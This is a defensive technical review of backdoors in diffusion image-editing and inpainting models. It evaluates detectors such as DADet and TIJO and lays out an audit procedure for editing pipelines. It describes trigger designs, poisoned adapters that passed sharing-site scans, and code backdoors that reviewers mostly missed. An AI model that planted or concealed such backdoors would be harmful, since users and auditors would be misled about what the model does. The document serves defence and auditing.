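Yu and colleagues tested the detector against Li and colleagues' attack on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered inputs, with a hat and a cat as targets. Recall, the share of triggered inputs that the detector flagged, was 99% in each test. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that had a trigger, was 97% to 99%. Recall and precision were both at least 99% for inpainting models that Yu and colleagues backdoored using a visible grey box or stop sign in the photo as the trigger.

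Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where few photos have triggers. The figures imply the detector wrongly flags 1% to 3% of clean inputs. If one photo in 1,000 had a trigger, only about 3% to 9% of the flagged photos would have one. A service could use *DADet* to choose photos for a slower check, but shouldn't reject every flagged photo.

Yu and colleagues describe the trigger limits, 8/255 and 16/255, as $\ell_2$ norms, which measure the size of the whole pattern. On a 64-by-64-pixel image, even the larger limit would then allow an average change of only about 0.0006 per value, a fraction of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. They probably meant a limit on each value, which would be close to the 0.04 and 0.06 that Li and colleagues used.

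The comparison with the photo is also unclear for inpainting. According to its supplement, *DADet* (2025) computes the score only inside the masked region, but the conditioning image is blank there, and Yu and colleagues don't explain what they compare the estimates with.

The method may also work less well on instruction-following editors, which they didn't test. Three clean edits of a street photo would all show the same street, so $H$ would be high even without a trigger. The detector would then depend mostly on $D$, which is also high when a user asks for a drastic change. A backdoor that only turned the snowy street black and white might not raise the score much.

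*DADet* also detects adversarial pictures, so a flagged photo doesn't prove that the editor has a backdoor. On inpainting with Stable Diffusion, *DADet* flagged 84% to 87% of photos protected with PhotoGuard. The defender would still need to try the photo in a clean editor.

The supplement tests *DADet* against attackers who know about it, but they made adversarial images instead of training a backdoor. In two of the three inpainting tests, their changes had almost no effect on the output, so there was nothing to detect. It is unknown how *DADet* would perform against someone who took it into account while training the editor.

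### When a detector scores worse than chance

Guo and colleagues also tested TIJO, an inversion method that can search for triggers in text, pictures or both. It looks for picture triggers in the features of an object detector rather than in the pixels. Guo and colleagues report that TIJO "fails to effectively detect" TrojanEdit, based on its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

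All twelve of their results are below 50%. An AUC of 11% means that the clean model gets the higher score 89% of the time, so a defender who reversed the verdict would have a fairly good detector:

| What TIJO searched | AUC reported | AUC with the verdict reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 14% to 33% | 67% to 86% |
| Picture | 11% to 24% | 76% to 89% |
| Both | 19% to 41% | 59% to 81% |

A detector with no information about the backdoor would have an AUC of around 50%. Consistently lower AUCs suggest that the detection scores contain useful information but are reversed. Inversion methods usually produce a loss, and a low loss means that the search found a working trigger. If Guo and colleagues mistakenly treated a high loss as suspicious, every AUC would be reversed.

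TrojanEdit doesn't explain how the scores were calculated, how many models were tested or how TIJO was adapted to editors, which don't normally contain an object detector. If only a few models were tested, an AUC far below 50% could also be due to chance. Before anyone could rely on the reversed detector, the direction of the score would have to be chosen on one set of models and tested on another. The published results don't show that TrojanEdit escapes detection.

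### What each defence inspects, and the evidence on editors

| Defence | What it inspects or changes | Main setting tested | Evidence on editing or inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | Response to shifted noise | Unconditional models | Success on BadDiffusion inpainting without text, but no figures |
| Diff-Cleanse, TERD | Response to shifted noise | Unconditional models | None found |
| Clean fine-tuning | Weights | Unconditional models | None found |
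| Adversarial neuron pruning | Weights | Unconditional models | None found |
| Clipping | Picture under construction | Unconditional models | None found |
| Image compression | User's photo | Editors | TrojanEdit's ASR stayed above 85%; most hidden watermarks survived |
| Fine-pruning, as Guo and colleagues describe it | Weights | Editors | TrojanEdit's ASR stayed above 85% after 10% pruning |
| TIJO | Possible triggers in text and pictures | Models that answer questions about pictures | AUC of 11% to 41% on TrojanEdit, or 59% to 89% if reversed |
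| T2IShield, NaviT2I, textual perturbation | Prompt and the model's response to it | Text-to-image generators | None found |
| UFID, *BlackMirror* | Finished pictures | Text-to-image generators | None found |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | Noise predictions | Text-to-image generators | None found |
| *DADet* | User's photo and early estimates of the result | Inpainting models | 99% recall and 97% to 99% precision on Li and colleagues' attack |

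## What should an audit of an editing pipeline cover?

An audit should check the files that make up the editor, test its behavior before release, and monitor it in use. No current method can prove that an editor has no backdoor, but an audit can rule out some kinds of tampering, find backdoors that ordinary inputs activate, and keep the records needed to investigate a suspicious edit.

Nobody appears to have published a complete audit of an editing model. The procedure below therefore combines established security practice, results from other kinds of model, and inference:

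| Step | What it can reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| List the files, check hashes and signatures | Files that somebody changed after the supplier signed them | Established security practice |
| Scan the files | Malicious code, but not backdoors in weights | Established security practice |
| Inspect the model's code | Backdoors written as code | A small study, in which reviewers mostly failed |
| Compare with a trusted version | Differences in ordinary outputs | Measurements on image generators |
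| Cross clean and suspect inputs | Whether the trigger is in the text, the photo or both | Tests on InstructPix2Pix with known triggers; using it on unknown triggers is an inference |
| Vary the mask | Whether the trigger is in one part of the photo | Inference |
| Re-run requests after release | Unexpected content that keeps returning | Tests on image generators; inference for editors |

### List every file and where it came from

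An editor that adds snow to a street photo may use an image encoder, one or more text encoders, a denoiser, a control network and several adapters. It also needs configuration files, the code that defines the model, and a program that resizes the photo and pastes pixels back. Since almost any of these can carry a backdoor, the auditor should record the source, version and hash of each. A hash, or checksum, is a short string computed from a file's contents, so changing even one weight changes the hash.

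The most detailed current checklist is the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's (2026) list of minimum contents for an AI "software bill of materials", an inventory of a system's parts. For each model, the inventory should give the producer, version, hash, known limitations and lineage, including any earlier model that the producer fine-tuned. It should also describe how data moves between components. Lineage is particularly useful for image-editing models, because developers usually build them from text-to-image generators.

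The checklist is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has published a similar update for ordinary software inventories, which adds the hash of each component and the signature of whoever wrote the inventory. The US standards agency NIST is developing security controls for AI systems, including controls for model weights and configuration settings, but in January 2026 it was still collecting comments on an outline of the controls for predictive AI (NIST, 2026).

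Hashes are most useful when a component should be identical to a public one. If the supplier claims to use a public text encoder unchanged, its hash should match the public file's. A match rules out tampering with that encoder since its release. A mismatch may be innocent, because converting a file to a different numerical precision also changes its hash. If the hashes differ, the auditor can load both files and compare the weights.

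Subtracting the public weights from the suspect ones shows which layers changed, but not whether the changes are malicious. It may also reveal an adapter that the supplier merged into the model without listing it. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer, so the difference should have an unusually low rank.

### What signatures and file scans can't tell

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signed list of hashes for all of a model's files, because separate signatures can become inconsistent as files change. The user should verify the list after downloading the model, and ideally again just before loading it. The auditor should also check for files that aren't on the list.

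The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) already has free software for signing models, which it says works with models of any format or size. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. Google (2025) said it planned to build the software into the upload process of model-sharing sites.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't protect against a supplier who plants a backdoor and then signs the result. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and agencies in seven other countries likewise note that verification doesn't cover changes made before publication. The signer can also attach claims about the training data or test results, but CoSAI leaves users to decide whether to trust the signer.

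File scans check for malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file in a repository at each commit. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so an auditor shouldn't treat a missing warning as a pass.

Pickle files need special care because loading one can run code. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the site lists the functions a pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones, but this is "not 100% foolproof". Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a stricter tool that allows only imports from an approved list. The joint guidance recommends instead using formats that cannot run code.

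None of these scans can detect a backdoor in the weights. A backdoored denoiser contains the same kind of numbers as a clean one, and the backdoor comes from their combined effect. A safe file format can therefore hold a backdoored model. *Customization under Fire* uploaded poisoned adapters to two sharing sites, and the adapters passed the checks on both.

### Why reading the code is not enough

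Briglia and colleagues wrote backdoors into model code and tested whether people could find them. They gave 14 machine-learning practitioners, mostly PhD students, four files each: a clean and a backdoored version of the code for Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, and for BLIP, which the team used to search for pictures that match a text. The backdoor made up about 1% to 1.5% of each altered file.

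The participants first had 15 minutes to choose their preferred version of each model, without knowing that any file might contain a backdoor. Eight preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL file and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP file. Nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them, described roughly how the backdoor would work, and gave them five more minutes. One person found the Qwen3-VL backdoor, nobody found the one in BLIP, and several people flagged harmless code.

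A five-minute test with fourteen people is too small to estimate how often a professional review would succeed. It was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because the participants already had the right files. An auditor who has the official code should instead use a program to list every line that differs, which leaves only the small part that somebody changed to review. If the supplier's code isn't necessary, running the weights with trusted code is safer still.

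Briglia and colleagues also built an automatic detector. As a model processes an input, each layer produces a new internal representation, $h$. The detector measures how similar each representation is to the next:

$$\psi(x)=\big[\cos(h_0,h_1),\ \cos(h_1,h_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(h_{L-1},h_L)\big]$$

Their backdoor adds a vector at one layer, which disturbs this sequence. An isolation forest algorithm learns the normal pattern from clean inputs and flags inputs that deviate from it.

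| Model | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Alarms that stopped after removing or correcting the most suspicious word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 92.4% | 9.93% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% | 2.6% | 98.2% |

The last column shows that the detector can often identify the trigger word as well as the suspicious input, which is useful to an investigator.

The detector in this defence measures the model's activity, although the abstract describes the defence as inspecting the code distributed with a model. The detector would find nothing in a test with only clean inputs, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use. It could plausibly work on an editor's text encoder, which has the same kind of layers. Briglia and colleagues didn't test it on an editor or on triggers in photos, and they calibrated it only for backdoors that act at a single layer.

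### Compare the suspect editor with a trusted one

The auditor should next run the suspect editor and a trusted version with the same photos, instructions, masks, settings and random seeds. A seed fixes the starting noise, so matching seeds removes much of the ordinary variation between runs. The trusted version could be the official release or the earlier model named in the lineage. If neither exists, the auditor could compare several unrelated editors, although their edits will differ for many reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

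Lin and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their benchmark *BackdoorDM*, using the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They gave clean and backdoored models the same clean prompts and noise, then measured the difference between the pictures with LPIPS. The table includes two versions of PaaS, an attack that uses methods for teaching a generator a new concept from a few pictures. All five attacks replace a dog with a cat.

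| Attack | LPIPS from the clean model, clean prompts | ASR, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| PaaS, textual inversion | 0.0055 | 88.7% |
| RickRolling | 0.1745 | 96.8% |
| EvilEdit | 0.1783 | 61.1% |
| BadT2I | 0.2133 | 40.3% |
| PaaS, DreamBooth | 0.5877 | 51.3% |

The first attack left clean pictures almost unchanged, yet its trigger worked nearly nine times in ten. Matching outputs on clean inputs therefore don't rule out a backdoor. Different outputs don't prove there is one, because harmless fine-tuning also changes them. The auditor should look for a consistent difference, such as the same logo appearing in many of the suspect editor's pictures.

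The test requests should include possible triggers that users might include by accident: exclamation marks, brand names, requests for famous art styles, badly compressed photos and photos with ordinary watermarks. The auditor can also replace look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "o", with standard ones and check whether the edit changes. These tests are based on triggers that researchers have demonstrated, but nobody has tested how many backdoors they would uncover.

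### Find which input contains the trigger

Suppose a user asks an editor to "make it snow" in a street photo and gets a cat. The auditor can replace the photo with a similar one from another source, replace the instruction with a paraphrase such as "cover the street in snow", and try all four combinations. The results would suggest where the trigger is:

| Both replaced | Original photo, new instruction | New photo, original instruction | Both original | Likely explanation |
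|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Cat | Snow | Cat | Trigger in the photo |
| Snow | Snow | Cat | Cat | Trigger in the instruction |
| Snow | Cat | Cat | Cat | Either input is enough |
| Snow | Snow | Snow | Cat | Both inputs are necessary |
| Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | A general fault, or a trigger that both replacements kept |

Wang and colleagues ran these four conditions on InstructPix2Pix, but they had planted the triggers themselves and knew what to remove. An auditor doesn't know the trigger, so a replacement might keep it. For example, "cover the street in snow!" would keep a trigger that was an exclamation mark. Testing several different replacements would make the results less likely to mislead.

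Their scoring method also requires a known target. An auditor could use the suspicious picture in place of the target and the trusted editor's output in place of the correct result.

Auditors should also run every combination through the trusted editor to rule out an adversarial photo or a faint hidden picture. Four combinations, two editors and five seeds come to 40 edits per suspicious request, so the full test makes sense only after something has gone wrong.

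For an inpainting model, the auditor should also vary the mask's size, shape and position while keeping the photo and text the same. If the trigger is a small patch, the target should disappear when the mask covers the patch. A trigger pattern spread across the whole photo would probably survive most masks, because Li and colleagues trained their attack with random masks. The auditor should save the model's output before the program pastes the original pixels over it.

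### Score the request and the rest of the photo separately

For each edit, the auditor should check whether the editor made the requested change and whether it preserved everything else. Suppose a user asks to add snow to a color photo of a street. A picture of a cat fails both tests, a snowy street in black and white passes only the first, and an unchanged photo passes only the second.

The two scores can diverge for styles as well as for swapped objects. When Lin and colleagues tested attacks that make generated images black and white, RickRolling had a higher ASR than BadT2I (96.3% against 91.3%) but preserved less of the rest of the prompt (65.9% against 90.7%).

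The trusted editor should provide the baseline for both scores.

### How much can 1,000 clean edits prove?

Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 clean edits and the target never appears. If the true rate of accidental activation is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For $n$ edits:

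$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 edits, the limit $p$ is about 0.3%. Lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 edits, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million. At one second per edit, three million edits would take one graphics card 35 days.

This limit applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. If the auditor used only holiday photos, it may not hold for paintings or screenshots. It also depends on the auditor recognising every activation, which is easy with a cat but hard with a small logo.

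The calculation says nothing about a secret trigger that the test never contained. If a share $q$ of the test inputs contain the trigger, and the trigger works with probability $a$, the chance of at least one activation is

$$1-(1-qa)^n$$

The table applies this to three triggers from earlier experiments. The shares of ordinary inputs that contain them are assumptions.

| Trigger | Share of inputs with the trigger | ASR | Chance of an activation in 1,000 edits |
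|---|---|---|---|
| "!" in the instruction | 2% | 96% | More than 99.99% |
| A picture in the style of *Starry Night* | 0.1% | 61.5% | 46% |
| A hidden watermark with the attacker's message | Practically 0 | 95.6% | Practically 0 |

Ordinary testing is therefore good at finding triggers that people use by accident but very poor at finding secret ones. Running a million clean photos through the editor would hardly improve the result in the last row.

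Subtle targets need a different calculation, because a clean editor may also add a logo occasionally. Suppose the auditor sends each of 1,000 requests to both editors. In 24 cases only the suspect editor adds the logo, and in 8 cases only the trusted one does. Cases in which both or neither add it don't help distinguish the editors. If the editors were equally likely to add the logo, the 32 cases in which they differ should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would happen only about 0.7% of the time.

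That looks convincing if the auditor chose the logo in advance. If the auditor checked 100 logos, chance alone could easily produce one such result. The auditor can address this by repeating the test for that logo on new requests.

### Keep enough information to repeat an edit

Testing before release can't find most secret triggers, so checks have to continue while people use the editor. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing models throughout their life and monitoring their inputs and outputs. It also recommends keeping a register of approved versions that have been verified and tested.

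An editing service would need to log the exact model version, adapters and their strengths, instruction, mask, seed and guidance settings. It would also need to keep both the uploaded photo and the smaller version the model received, since resizing can destroy a trigger. Without these records, an investigator may be unable to reproduce the fault or run the four-way test. If the model reads a whole conversation, the log would also need the earlier messages.

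These logs create a privacy risk because they contain people's photos. The joint guidance warns that large stores of personal data attract attackers. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most photos quickly and keep only those from requests that a user or detector has flagged.

### Re-running suspicious requests

A service can repeat a suspicious request with a paraphrased instruction or a slightly altered photo, as a quicker version of the four-way test.

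The alteration has to be strong enough to destroy a hidden watermark. Chen and colleagues' better hidden watermark usually survived JPEG compression but rarely survived rotation. Rotating a square photo by 9 degrees, the mildest angle in their tests, and cropping away the empty corners removes about 24% of the photo. Few users would accept that loss, so the service should use the altered version only as a check and, if it passes, deliver an edit of the original.

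The best evidence on re-running requests comes from *BlackMirror*. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it caught an average of 95.4% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 15.1% of clean ones. Without its second stage, which repeats the request with a varied prompt, it wrongly flagged 93.1% of clean prompts.

The benefit levelled off at about five repetitions. If 93% of clean requests need five extra images, the average request takes between five and six images instead of one. If one request in 1,000 contained a trigger, only about one flagged request in 160 would be a real attack.

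A service could re-run a random sample of requests, along with any that users report, and use the four-way test only on results that remain suspicious. This would avoid blocking everything that such a detector flags. The random sample would be more likely to reveal a common trigger than one that an attacker uses on a single person. Nobody has measured whether *BlackMirror* produces more or fewer false alarms on editors than on generators.

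### What an editing benchmark would need

A benchmark with known backdoors would show which of these steps work. *BackdoorDM* covers nine attacks and four defences, but only for unconditional models and text-to-image generators. Lin and colleagues name text-to-speech and text-to-video as possible extensions but don't mention editing.

| | *BackdoorDM* | What an editing benchmark should add |
|---|---|---|
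| Models | A CIFAR-10 model and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Inpainting models, InstructPix2Pix and newer editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext |
| Triggers | In the noise or the text | In the photo, or in the photo and text together |
| Targets | Fixed pictures, patches, styles, and added or replaced objects | Edits that the model refuses, and changes to the user's own photo |
| Preservation | Whether the picture keeps the rest of the prompt | Whether the edit keeps the rest of the photo |
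| Defences | Two for triggers in noise, two for triggers in text | Defences that inspect the photo, such as *DADet* |
| Handling of inputs | Changes to the prompt | Resizing, compression, cropping and different masks |

An editing benchmark would also need clean models fine-tuned on the same photos and instructions as the backdoored ones. Chen and colleagues did not include this comparison in their tests.

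The benchmark should also include adversarial photos, photos with faint logos, and editors with protective backdoors, to show which of these each detector flags. Its organisers should keep some triggers secret from defence designers, since a real auditor won't know the trigger either.
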